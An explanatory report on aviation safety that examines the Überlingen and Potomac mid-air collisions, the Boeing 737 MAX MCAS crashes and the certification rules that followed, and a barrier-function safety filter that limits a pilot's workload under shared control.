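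But he learned of the change only from that radio report. TCAS equipment could in principle send its commands to the ground automatically, but this function was not yet in use. Authority could therefore pass to the cockpit many seconds before the controller knew.

### Überlingen: two correct instructions that did not fit together

Both jets were flying at 36,000 feet under the control of the Zurich centre. Two controllers had started the night shift there, but once traffic had thinned, one went to rest in a lounge, out of earshot. This was never official procedure, but controllers had done it for years and managers tolerated it. The controller who stayed did the planning and the radar control for the whole airspace, guided approaches to Friedrichshafen airport, and took on part of the supervisor's job. His assistant was not qualified to control aircraft. He worked at two neighbouring screens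 with different map scales and radio frequencies, and had to move between them to talk to different aircraft.

That night technicians were also changing the centre's computer systems. Their work removed the visual conflict alert from the controller's screens and cut the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. The instructions for the work didn't explain what he would lose. Managers had assigned two extra people to support him and the technicians, but he didn't know why those two were there.

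| Time (UTC) | What happened | What someone did not know |
|---|---|---|
| 21:15 | The second controller leaves to rest. | Neither controller knows that a delayed Airbus is coming to Friedrichshafen. |
| 21:23 | The direct telephone lines go off. | Neighbouring centres do not know about the work. |
| 21:30:11 | The passenger jet, a Tupolev, reports at 36,000 feet. | The controller does not notice that the cargo jet, a Boeing 757, has just reached the same level, 64 nautical miles away. |
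| 21:33:36 | After a conflict alert, controllers in Karlsruhe begin to call Zurich. Eleven attempts fail. | The Zurich controller does not know that they have an alert. |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend. | He does not know that TCAS has already warned both crews. |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. | The controller does not know about either command. |
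| 21:35:19 | The 757's crew report a "TCAS descent". | The controller does not hear them. |
| 21:35:32 | The jets collide at 34,890 feet. | |

The fallback assumption had failed before either jet was in danger, because nobody left in the room could catch a mistake by the controller. He was busy with the Airbus, and the backup telephone he needed for that work was faulty. To keep the required distance between the jets, he had to instruct the Tupolev by 21:33:49 to descend. He did so a minute later and used the word "expedite", which BFU considers too weak for a situation that called for "immediately".

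The 757's crew started down within about two seconds of the TCAS command and reached the expected rate of descent after twelve seconds. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend when their command came. The copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, said that the TCAS command was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. Seven seconds after the TCAS command, the controller repeated his instruction because nobody had acknowledged it, and this ended the crew's discussion.

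The Tupolev's crew disobeyed TCAS, but their rules contradicted each other. Their flight manual banned manoeuvres against a TCAS command, but it also described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and called the command to climb a recommendation. The international rules were no clearer, since a technical annex warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to a TCAS command, while the operating procedures left the choice to the pilot's best judgement. Unlike the 757's pilots, the Tupolev's pilots had not practised TCAS commands in a simulator, because their airline had no simulator with TCAS, and Russia did not require the system on domestic flights.

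BFU found that the controller's order, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. The aircraft would also have passed well clear of each other if both crews had followed TCAS. The relief assumption failed here because the transfer of authority to the cockpits took effect in only one of them and did more harm at that moment than leaving authority with the controller would have.

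TCAS could not correct the error afterwards. The version on board could reverse its commands only after one aircraft had crossed the other's altitude and was more than 100 feet beyond it. The jets were descending together, less than 100 feet apart vertically, so this condition was never met. Instead, TCAS commanded the 757 to descend faster, and when the crew complied, the vertical gap shrank. The automation assumption held in the narrow sense that the software did what its designers intended, but its logic for handling a pilot who went the wrong way did not cover two aircraft descending together.

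The controller saw the Tupolev start to descend, considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus. His radar picture updated only every 12 seconds. At 21:35:12 it showed the 757 just 100 feet low, within the normal tolerance, and the next update came eight seconds before the collision. Because the channel had been busy, the 757's crew had been following TCAS for more than 20 seconds before they reported their descent, and when they did, the Airbus was calling on the other frequency. An audible conflict alert had gone off at 21:35:00, but nobody in the room heard it. Technical checks later found no fault in the alert.

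Zurich had a warning in May 2001, when the same controller, also working a sector alone, allowed two aircraft to come too close. The company held a 30-minute debriefing and added a distance scale to the radar screens, but it continued to leave one controller working alone. The scale was among the features missing on the night of the collision.

### The rule that crews follow TCAS

BFU concluded that the only procedure compatible with TCAS is for the crew to follow its command without delay, whatever the controller has said, and report it. Code7700's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, a page on a pilot training website, says that the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets the global rules, now agrees that TCAS takes priority over the controller. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide, the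 Swiss company that ran the Zurich centre, accepted the criticism of its training and safety management.

The rule settles which instruction takes priority, but crews still have to follow it within a few seconds, possibly while a controller is urging them to do the opposite. Many commands also look unnecessary to crews. NTSB notes that TCAS often issues them when pilots are keeping clear of each other by eye, because its logic does not allow for the smaller distances this involves. A crew that has seen several such commands has a reason to hesitate at the next one. The assumption that crews will comply therefore has to be checked against flight recordings, which show how fast and in which direction a crew responded.

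American guidance from 2001 let crews disregard a command if they had definitely seen the other aircraft and could stay clear of it. The Überlingen collision shows how risky this exception can be at night. The Tupolev's crew had seen the 757's lights almost a minute before it, but in the dark nobody could judge the 757's altitude or path by eye.

Some Airbus airliners can now fly a TCAS command through the autopilot. This removes the pilots' reaction time on that aircraft, although the crew of the other one may still be flying by hand. Even with the rule and the autopilot, the controller knows that authority has passed to TCAS only if he hears a radio report or an automatic message reaches his screen in time.

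### The Potomac: seven seconds of questions

At Reagan National, a "local" controller handles aeroplanes landing and taking off, and a "helicopter" controller handles the helicopters that follow charted routes along the river. On the evening of the accident, one controller was doing both jobs. Aeroplane and helicopter crews used separate frequencies, so they could hear the controller but not each other. The controller asked the crew of American Airlines flight 5342 to switch to runway 33 to make room for departures. The approach path to that runway passes close to a helicopter route.

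| Time (EST) | What happened | What someone did not know |
|---|---|---|
| 20:46:02 | The controller tells the helicopter's crew about an airliner "circling" to runway 33, 6.5 nautical miles away. | The word "circling" does not come through in the helicopter. |
| Seconds later | The helicopter's instructor pilot reports the traffic in sight, and the controller lets the crew keep clear of it by eye. | The controller does not know that they have not identified the right aeroplane. |
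| 20:47:33 | A conflict alert begins in the tower. | The controller has not told the airliner's crew about the helicopter. |
| About 20:47:39 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory in the airliner. The controller asks the helicopter's crew if they have it in sight. | The airliner's crew do not know how serious the conflict is. |
| 20:47:42 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the airliner. | A 0.8-second transmission from the helicopter blocks the instruction. |
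| 20:47:59 | The aircraft collide at about 278 feet. | |

The arrangement approved at 20:46 is called visual separation. A pilot who has another aircraft in sight becomes responsible for staying clear of it, and no minimum distance applies. Without it, controllers around Reagan National would have had to keep these two aircraft at least 1.5 miles apart or 500 feet apart vertically. A former manager told the NTSB that the tower relied on visual separation by pilots "99% of the time".

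Visual separation, like a TCAS command, moves authority from the controller to a cockpit, but it involves no automation. Unlike the Zurich controller, the Washington controller knew that authority had moved, because he had approved the transfer, but the crew could not do the job. Five aeroplanes were approaching in the dark, and the crew were looking through night vision goggles at a background of city lights. One experienced army instructor told investigators that he had sometimes claimed to see traffic before he had found it, because otherwise he might have to wait. The fallback assumption failed even though the crew had asked for the responsibility and accepted it.

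The tower's conflict alert worked, starting 26 seconds before the collision, and the controller spoke to the helicopter's crew about six seconds later. FAA rules call for an urgent safety alert that suggests a turn or a change of altitude if possible, but he asked the crew a question instead and never warned the airliner. By 20:47:44 the helicopter's crew had again asked to keep clear by eye, and he had again agreed. The NTSB found that safety alerts to both crews could have led them to avoid the collision.

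His response is easier to understand because the alert had gone off five times in the last 18 minutes, and controllers said it often went off for aircraft that were already moving apart. It also looks and sounds the same whether two aircraft are about to collide or are just near each other. As with the hypothetical overload detectors, frequent false alarms made the true one less informative, and the controller had only a few seconds to work out for himself what it meant.

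Tablets in the helicopter ran an application that could have warned the pilots 48 seconds before the collision. The pilots did not usually watch the tablets at low level, and they could not have heard the warning because their helmets could not receive the sound. In Zurich, too, the people who needed the audible alert could not hear it.

### TCAS near the ground and its successor

When TCAS issued its traffic advisory, the airliner was 448 feet above the ground. This was too low for TCAS to issue a command, and only about 50 feet above the height where spoken warnings stop. Below 900 feet, TCAS also warns later, about 20 seconds before the aircraft are predicted to be closest. The crew were hand-flying a turn towards a short runway at night and did not discuss the warning. They noticed the helicopter about one second before the collision.

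TCAS worked as designed, but the design kept it from acting near the ground, even though the trigger condition was present. At that height, preventing a collision depended on the controller and on the pilots seeing the other aircraft, and both safeguards failed at the same time.

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, also uses the position and velocity that many aircraft broadcast, and it replaces fixed rules with a model of how likely a collision is. FAA studies found that the version for aeroplanes, ACAS Xa, improved safety by 20% in simulated encounters and produced 65% fewer alerts. Engineers completed its technical standard in 2018, but Europe did not accept it until March 2025, and no aircraft was using it in service when the NTSB published its report in January 2026. The version for helicopters, ACAS Xr, was still in development.

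With its current altitude limits, ACAS Xa would have warned the airliner's crew about eight seconds earlier but still given them no command. When the NTSB simulated the accident with lower limits, the crew received a command and the risk of collision fell by more than 90%. The helicopter had no collision avoidance system of its own, so only the airliner would have manoeuvred.

That figure still depends on the pilots. ACAS X issues commands but leaves the flying to the crew, so any simulation or mathematical proof that it keeps aircraft apart must assume how soon, how strongly and in which direction the crew will respond. TCAS assumes that pilots obey after five seconds, accelerating at a quarter of *g*. That assumption does not fit the Tupolev's crew, or a crew who are about to land and suspect a false alarm. Lower limits would also produce more commands at airports where helicopters routinely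 pass close to landing aircraft. The NTSB therefore recommended that the FAA find out whether lower limits are safe and, if they are, require them.

### Who watches the controller's workload

After the accident, the controller said that he had begun to feel "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before it, but that his workload had since become more manageable. The recordings show that his workload was increasing. He had eight aircraft on his frequencies seven minutes before the collision, ten about three and a half minutes before it, and twelve in the last minute and a half. His radio calls rose from about 4.5 a minute to 7.7 in the last three minutes. He spent 60% of the last two minutes talking or listening to pilots.

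His supervisor was in the tower and could have split the two positions. The supervisor remembered the night as normal, with the tower handling only one helicopter at a time in the hour before the accident, but the recordings show four or five helicopters in the last seven minutes. Three qualified controllers were on a break elsewhere in the building, and the supervisor agreed that he had enough staff. He had been supervising without a change of position for almost two and a half hours.

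Under the tower's procedures, the helicopter position should normally have had its own controller until 21:30 on weekdays, but on the day of the accident it had one for only about 80 minutes. In 2023 and 2024, managers had removed the requirements to log when and why supervisors combined the positions, so this routine exception no longer left a record that anyone could question. The NTSB listed the high workload of the combined positions among the causes, along with the tower's lack of a structured way to assess risk as conditions changed. The first cause it listed was that the FAA had placed a helicopter route next to an approach path and ignored years of warnings about it.

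In both accidents, extra help depended on someone deciding to ask for it. Adaptable arrangements have this weakness because a person has to notice the overload first. The Zurich controller also thought he could cope when the technicians began work, and according to BFU, his workload rose so gradually that he did not recognise the danger.

There is no evidence from either accident that a physiological monitor would have helped, because nobody recorded the controllers' brain signals or heart rates. In Zurich, the controller could have resolved the conflict with one timely instruction if he had noticed it. A high reading on a workload index would not have shown him which screen he was neglecting, and his colleague was out of earshot. The BFU found that the visual conflict alert would have drawn his attention in time if it had been on. In Washington, a monitor might have led the supervisor to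 split the positions when the controller first felt overwhelmed, but this is a guess. A count of aircraft and radio calls would have shown the later rise in workload without any sensors, and the written schedule already called for a second controller.

### What the FAA has changed

The NTSB made 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. It asked for limits on how long supervisors work without a break, tools that help them assess risk during a shift, and a written reason whenever they combine another position with local control. It also asked for conflict alerts that show how serious a conflict is, and for a way to warn controllers and pilots when one radio transmission blocks another.

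The FAA had acted on the most immediate danger before the report appeared. In February 2025 it cut arrivals on the main northbound runway from 36 an hour to 30 in good weather. Two years earlier, the regional approach control centre had asked for a cut to 32, but a tower manager told investigators that district management had called the request "too political". In March 2025 the FAA removed the stretch of helicopter route beside the airport from its charts, and banned using runway 33 during the few helicopter flights that remained. These changes don't require anyone to notice an overload or respond to an alarm.

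Tower staffing, however, has fallen since the accident, when 25 fully qualified controllers and four supervisors were available for work. By 5 January 2026, the FAA had authorised more positions of both kinds, but only 20 controllers and three supervisors were available.

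## The Boeing 737 MAX and the assumed reaction of its pilots

TCAS keeps two aircraft apart only if their pilots respond within seconds. Boeing also relied on pilots' reactions in its 737 MAX, assuming they would recognise and stop any false activation of a flight-control function called MCAS. A faulty sensor activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The same happened on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. According to Flightradar24, the second crash led to a 20-month worldwide grounding of the MAX.

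### How MCAS worked

The MAX has larger engines than the older 737 it is based on. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that these engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack. If this angle, between the wing and the oncoming air, becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Boeing changed the aircraft's aerodynamics and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter the tendency.

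MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust its angle, or "trim" the aircraft, with switches on the control wheel so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. MCAS trimmed the nose down by itself when the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps were fully retracted and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on speed. It moved the stabiliser back once the angle of attack fell below the threshold.

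MCAS was adaptive automation with a critical-event trigger, like TCAS. It took on part of the flying based on the measured state of the aircraft, without measuring anything about the pilots.

The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In a real approach to a stall, lowering the nose would reduce the reading and end the intervention. On Lion Air 610, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right throughout the flight, so the reading stayed high enough to trigger MCAS even after the nose was lowered.

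Pilots could interrupt or reverse the stabilizer movement with their trim switches. But if the angle-of-attack reading was still high, MCAS started again five seconds after they let go. To stop it permanently, they had to set two cutout switches, which disconnected the electric trim motor and left them to trim by hand. Extending the flaps also prevented MCAS from activating. The Lion Air crew had the flaps extended for almost two minutes. After the crew retracted them, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each activation but did not fully undo the last few.

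### How the pilots' reaction determined the hazard class

Before regulators approve an airliner, its manufacturer lists the ways each system can fail and classes the effect of each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. Boeing classed a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. In Boeing's analysis, a major failure had a remote probability and could reduce control or redundancy, or increase the crew's workload.

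According to the NTSB, Boeing's argument was roughly that pilots would readily notice the trim wheel turning, the flight path changing or the column getting heavier. They would be able to keep the aircraft level with the column or the trim switches, without exceptional skill or strength, and would immediately trim away the extra force. If the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser, an emergency with a memorised procedure that includes setting the cutout switches. Boeing therefore concluded that a false activation would cause only some extra work.

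These assumptions were in line with FAA guidance, which said a pilot can be assumed to take "immediate action" to reduce such forces. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, which quotes the final report of Indonesia's investigators, the KNKT, puts the assumed response time at three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer.

If the pilots respond more slowly, the same fault belongs in a higher class. The table illustrates this with the numerical limits engineers commonly attach to the classes.

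| Pilots' response to a false activation | Likely effect | Class | Usual limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stop it within seconds | extra workload | major | 1 in 100,000 |
| They stop it late, after a struggle | large loss of safety margin | hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| They do not stop it | loss of the aircraft | catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion |

The failure must therefore be 100 times rarer if the pilots respond late, and 10,000 times rarer if they don't respond at all. Classifying the failure as catastrophic would also have ruled out relying on one sensor, because under the usual fail-safe principle no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

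The assumption can also be written as a number. If false activations occur at a rate λ per flight hour and crews fail to recover from a share *q* of them, the rate of crashes is

λ*q*

Suppose λ is 1 in 100,000, the usual limit for a major failure. To keep crashes below 1 in a billion, *q* must be no more than 1 in 10,000. The NTSB describes three flights with this fault, two of which crashed. Three flights are too few to estimate *q* but enough to reject a value of 1 in 10,000.

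### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing checked its assumptions with pilots in an engineering flight simulator. Engineers moved the stabiliser at the speed and for the duration that MCAS would have commanded. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the force on the column and noticed the nose dropping. The tests did not include a failed angle-of-attack sensor because, Boeing told the NTSB, it wanted to evaluate the response to a false activation regardless of its cause.

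In a real aircraft, that sensor also feeds other systems. When it failed on Lion Air 610, the captain's stick shaker, which normally warns of a stall, began to vibrate his control column. The left speed and altitude displays disagreed with the right ones, and an alert appeared for each disagreement. The first officer had to ask air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed.

These alerts added work and made the fault harder to recognise. Disagreeing speed readings have their own checklist, and pilots usually respond to a stall warning by lowering the nose, whereas a crew fighting MCAS needs to raise it. The NTSB found that neither Boeing's safety assessment nor its simulator tests had examined how the combined alerts might affect pilots' choice of procedure. It compared the accidents with the 2009 loss of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, in which French investigators found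 that a succession of failure messages had not helped the crew diagnose a blocked speed sensor.

According to AirlineRatings, the Indonesian investigators also found that Boeing's simulator tests included neither repeated false activations nor the full 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement that MCAS could command at low speed. This is hard to reconcile with Boeing's statement to the NTSB that the tests covered activation to MCAS's maximum authority. After Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in March 2016, pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator, and Boeing kept the hazard classification unchanged.

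Boeing assumed that pilots would respond quickly, so it classed the failure as only major. That class did not require the tests that could have disproved the assumption, which made the argument circular. The investigators attributed the missing tests partly to the lower hazard class.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. Two called for Boeing and the makers of all other US-certified airliners to consider every alert that could accompany a failure when they assume that pilots will respond immediately and correctly, and to improve designs, procedures or training where necessary. Another asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators. Two called for better methods of testing assumptions about pilots and for rules requiring manufacturers to use them. The last two called for standards for diagnostic tools that show crews what to do first, and then for airliners to have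 such tools. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

The second crash shows that even the right procedure could fail if the crew carried it out late. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence of events from the preliminary accident report.

| When | What happened | What the crew had to deal with |
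|---|---|---|
| Shortly after lift-off | The left sensor's reading jumps to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. | The stick shaker vibrates, speeds and altitudes disagree, and a general caution alert comes on. |
| After the flaps retract | MCAS trims the nose down for nine seconds. | They have to pull harder on the column to keep climbing. |
| About 3 seconds later | The captain trims the nose up but only partly undoes the movement. | Some of the extra force remains. |
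| About 5 seconds after he stops | MCAS activates again, and he fully counters this second movement. | The aircraft is still out of trim from the first one. |
| Shortly afterwards | The crew discuss the cutout switches and apparently set them. | They have lost electric trim and must keep pulling to stay level. |
| About 32 seconds before impact | Two brief electric trim inputs suggest that the switches are on again. | MCAS can move the stabiliser again. |
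| 5 seconds after those inputs | MCAS trims the nose down, and the aircraft begins to dive. | They do not recover. |

The captain's first trim input came about 12 seconds after MCAS began to move the stabiliser. He may have pulled on the column sooner, but holding the nose up does not remove the cause. The aircraft had only just taken off, and he was already dealing with a false stall warning and unreliable instruments.

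The crew used the cutout switches, as Boeing's argument required, but this only stopped further electric movement of the stabiliser and did not move it back. The crew probably switched the power on again to get help from the motor, although the flight data do not record their reason. The fallback assumption failed because Boeing treated setting the switches as the end of the problem, when this crew still had to hold up a heavy nose and trim by hand.

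### Crew actions, training and maintenance

Some investigators put more weight on the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. The evidence for this view is clearest in the Lion Air accident. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) links the accident to a faulty sensor installed before the previous flight and to an incomplete defect entry after that flight, which left the fault uncorrected.

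On that previous flight, another crew had the same false reading and landed safely. After several activations, the captain moved the cutout switches to the cutout position. He moved them back to normal, saw the problem return almost immediately, and returned them to cutout for the rest of the flight. He then told an engineer about the disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a pressure warning light. The NTSB's account of what he reported does not mention his use of the cutout switches or the stick shaker, which had vibrated throughout the flight.

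The safe landing of this flight supports the view that trained pilots could handle the failure, but it shows only that recovery was possible, not that almost every crew would recover. The captain recognised the failure only after several activations, and the NTSB concluded that the responses on all three flights differed from Boeing's assumptions.

DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Indonesian authorities also cited a lack of proper pilot training. Boeing's documents contributed to this lack. The Jakarta Post (2019) reports that the KNKT told victims' families that crews had found it harder to respond because flight manuals and training gave no guidance on MCAS.

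The dispute over Ethiopian 302 was sharper. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reports that Ethiopia's investigators found the probable cause to be repeated nose-down movements triggered by false sensor data. The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments after Ethiopia left them out of the final report. Reuters' *U.S. safety experts dispute aspects of Ethiopia 737-MAX air crash findings* (2022) reports that US experts thought the investigation had paid too little attention to crew training and emergency procedures. French investigators also published separate comments.

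Some evidence supports the American view. On 7 November 2018, four months before the Ethiopian crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms of a false reading. It told pilots to set the cutout switches and leave them there for the rest of the flight, but the Ethiopian crew apparently switched them back on.

These findings do not justify Boeing's safety argument, because a manufacturer sells the same aircraft to airlines with different training and maintenance. The assumed pilot response has to allow for poorly trained crews and incomplete repairs. The NTSB criticised the design assumptions in 2019 and the neglect of crew performance in 2022, and the two criticisms are consistent.

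### The redesign

In November 2020 the FAA approved changes to the MAX. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree by too much. It activates only once for each episode of high angle of attack, and pilots can always counter its movement with the column alone. Pilots also train for MCAS failures in a simulator.

The comparison makes a false activation much less likely. If each sensor read falsely high once in 100,000 flight hours and the failures were unrelated, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. A maintenance error affecting both sensors could make joint failures more common. The other two changes matter in that case because they give a slow crew time to respond without the aircraft getting further out of trim. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) cites the MCAS failures as a reason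 for a filter that limits faulty assistance.

### New rules on human response

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Its provisions in Title 49 of the U.S. Code require manufacturers to disclose to the FAA any system that changes an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. Flight manuals must describe the system and explain what to do if it fails. A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

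The Act gave the FAA two years to require safety assessments based on "realistic pilot response times" for significant changes to existing airliners. It also ordered an expert review of the assumptions used in certification, including those about how pilots respond to several conflicting alerts and how pilots' competence differs around the world.

A further provision, the strictest on response times, bars the FAA from certifying a new or modified airliner unless the manufacturer has used realistic response times, supported by test data or other validation and by the scientific consensus. But according to the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, this ban begins only after the FAA issues the regulations it decides are necessary based on the expert review. The text published in April 2026 still contains this condition. The FAA's own guidance had allowed the old assumption.

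Work on what counts as a realistic pilot response has moved slowly. Abbott (2021), in *FAA Human Factors and Systems Safety Activities*, reported that the FAA was starting a literature review of how quickly pilots respond to alerts. She also listed an international panel's recommendation to re-examine the three-second assumption for an out-of-trim aircraft. In response to advice that tests should combine several failures and use the skills expected of ordinary crews, the FAA (2022) promised to evaluate existing rules and standards. According to GAMA (2023), a working group of manufacturers was still making recommendations on response times and the choice of representative test pilots in May 2023.

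The FAA certified the smallest version, the MAX 7, on 3 August 2026, after requiring changes to its flight-control software and crew alerts. FAA (2026) says these changes address the Act and NTSB recommendations. The agency certified the largest version, the MAX 10, on 20 October. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, describes the MAX 10 as the first commercial aircraft certified under the Act's full requirements.

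The MAX 10's approval triggered two deadlines for the whole MAX family. From October 2027, every newly certificated MAX must have two safety enhancements, and from October 2029 no MAX may fly without them. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) lists them as a synthetic angle-of-attack system, which estimates the angle from other flight data, and a means of shutting off stall and overspeed warnings, or equivalents of both.

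A synthetic angle-of-attack measurement, calculated from other flight data, can help expose a false reading even if both physical sensors agree. A cutoff for the stick shaker would have let the Lion Air and Ethiopian crews silence it, but a crew must first decide that the stall warning is false. Tests of that decision would need to include the conflicting airspeed and altitude readings that Boeing's original simulator tests left out.

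## A mathematical guarantee for shared control and its conditions

Boeing's safety argument for MCAS depended on an assumption about how pilots would react. A mathematical proof of safety has to state such assumptions explicitly. In September 2026, Uzun and Yildiz published a proof of this kind for shared control, in which a pilot and an automatic assistant command the same control surface at the same time. Their software filters the assistant's commands, and they prove that it keeps the pilot's workload within limits even when the assistant is faulty, as long as the pilot and the aircraft behave as the model predicts.

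### How a barrier function works

A barrier function *b* turns the state of a system into a single number, which is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. A system that starts safe therefore stays safe if *b* never falls below zero. To prove that it never does, it is enough to show that

d*b*/d*t* ≥ −γ*b*

at all times, where γ is a positive constant. Under this condition *b* may fall quickly while it is large, but it has to fall more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not fall at all. The proof is short. The rate of change of *b*e<sup>γ*t*</sup> is e<sup>γ*t*</sup>(d*b*/d*t* + γ*b*), which the condition keeps at zero or above. The product therefore never drops below its starting value, so

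*b*(*t*) ≥ *b*(0)e<sup>−γ*t*</sup>

and the right-hand side can approach zero but never become negative.

Suppose a car is moving towards a wall and must stay at least two metres from it. If *x* is the distance to the wall in metres, then *b* = *x* − 2. Driving at speed *v* reduces *x*, so d*b*/d*t* = −*v*, and the condition becomes *v* ≤ γ(*x* − 2). With γ = 0.5 per second, the speed limits are as follows.

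| Distance to the wall | *b* | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 m | 20 m | 10 m/s |
| 18 m | 16 m | 8 m/s |
| 12 m | 10 m | 5 m/s |
| 4 m | 2 m | 1 m/s |
| 2 m | 0 m | 0 m/s |

If a driver keeps requesting 8 m/s, the software allows it until the car is 18 metres from the wall, then slows the car down. The car is 7.9 metres from the wall two seconds after it starts slowing and 4.2 metres away after four seconds, and it never gets closer than two metres.

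This guarantee assumes that the car can brake as hard as the rule requires. At 18 metres from the wall, the rule requires the car to slow down by 4 m/s every second. On ice that allows only 1 m/s every second, the car would need 32 metres to stop and would hit the wall, even though the mathematics is correct.

*Control Barrier Functions* (2019) traces the idea to Nagumo, who worked out in the 1940s the conditions under which a system never leaves a given set of states. Some later versions were stricter than necessary because they did not let *b* fall at all, so the car could never have approached the wall. The modern condition lets the car approach at a decreasing speed.

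Engineers call a set forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. In these proofs, "safe" means only that the system stays inside such a set. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) defines safety using a set that the user chooses, so if the user leaves a second wall out of that definition, the car can hit the wall without contradicting the theorem.

Software that enforces such a condition is called a safety filter. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) sets out the standard form, which picks the permitted command with the smallest squared difference from the one requested. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, describe filters more generally as having three parts: a fallback that aims only to avoid disaster, a monitor that checks whether the fallback would still work after the requested command, and a rule for replacing commands that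 fail the check. The car's fallback is braking, and Uzun and Yildiz's is switching the assistant off and letting the pilot fly alone.

### A pilot in the equations

In their model, the aircraft receives the sum of two commands,

*u* = *y*<sub>h</sub> + *y*<sub>a</sub>

where *y*<sub>h</sub> comes from the human pilot and *y*<sub>a</sub> from the assistant. If the pilot asks for three degrees of elevator, the movable surface at the tail that raises or lowers the nose, and the assistant asks for two, the elevator moves five. If the assistant asks for minus three, it cancels the pilot's command.

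The pilot's task is to keep the nose at a target pitch angle that changes over time. The simulated pilot reacts to the error ε, the difference between the target and the actual angle, according to

0.6 d*y*<sub>h</sub>/d*t* + *y*<sub>h</sub> = 3(ε + 0.2 dε/d*t*)

The 3 is the strength of the pilot's reaction, so a constant error of two degrees eventually produces a command of six. The 0.2 seconds represent anticipation, because the pilot also responds to how fast the error is changing. The 0.6 seconds are the delay in the pilot's nerves and muscles.

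Uzun and Yildiz define workload as

*w* = *y*<sub>h</sub>² + (d*y*<sub>h</sub>/d*t*)²

Large commands and fast changes both raise the workload measure. A command of 0.1 radians that is changing by 0.2 radians per second gives 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. The software can calculate this from the pilot's control movements, without electrodes or questionnaires. But moving the controls is only part of the pilot's work. A pilot who holds the controls still while trying to work out which of two speed displays is right has almost no workload by this definition.

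The filter must keep *w* between a lower limit *w*<sub>L</sub> and an upper limit *w*<sub>U</sub>, which gives two barrier functions, *w* − *w*<sub>L</sub> and *w*<sub>U</sub> − *w*. The lower limit matters because an assistant that leaves the pilot too little to do can put them out of the loop.

Moving the elevator changes how fast the pitch rate is changing, but it takes time to affect the pitch angle and the pitch rate. The pilot reacts only to those two, so the assistant's current command cannot alter the pilot's current workload. This keeps the calculation simple, because the filter can treat that workload as known when it chooses the command. Each barrier then sets either a maximum or a minimum for *y*<sub>a</sub>. The permitted commands form a range that includes zero, and if the assistant's command falls outside it, the filter substitutes the nearest end of the range.

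### Limits that move with the fault

The remaining problem is how to set the workload limits, since the right amount of work depends on the manoeuvre. In a 2025 method, Uzun and Yildiz calculated the limits from the actual flight. This works as long as the assistant functions correctly. A faulty assistant pushes the aircraft off course, and the pilot has to work harder to correct it. Because the software calculates the limits from this disturbed flight, it counts the extra work as normal and raises the limits.

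In a much simplified example, the software estimates from the current flight how hard the pilot should be working and sets a limit 20% higher. At an estimate of 1.0, the limit is 1.2. A fault raises the pilot's workload to 1.15, the estimate rises to match, and the limit becomes 1.38. If the fault keeps raising the workload in steps of 15%, the workload doubles after five steps without crossing the limit.

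The independence assumption fails here, as it does with CODA's prediction model. Uzun and Yildiz solve this by calculating the limits from a simulated flight that the assistant cannot influence. From the moment the assistant is switched on, the software also simulates the same aircraft with the same target, flown by the model pilot alone. The limits follow this simulated pilot's workload. They still rise when the task gets harder, but a fault in the assistant doesn't affect them because the assistant's commands never enter the simulation.

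A baseline like this is useful only while the real aircraft stays close to the simulated one. A third barrier therefore limits the deviation *e* between them,

*b*₃ = η² − *e*<sup>T</sup>*We*

where η sets the permitted size of the deviation and the matrix *W* weights its components, such as differences in pitch and pitch rate. Uzun and Yildiz choose *W* so that the weighted deviation can never grow while the assistant is off.

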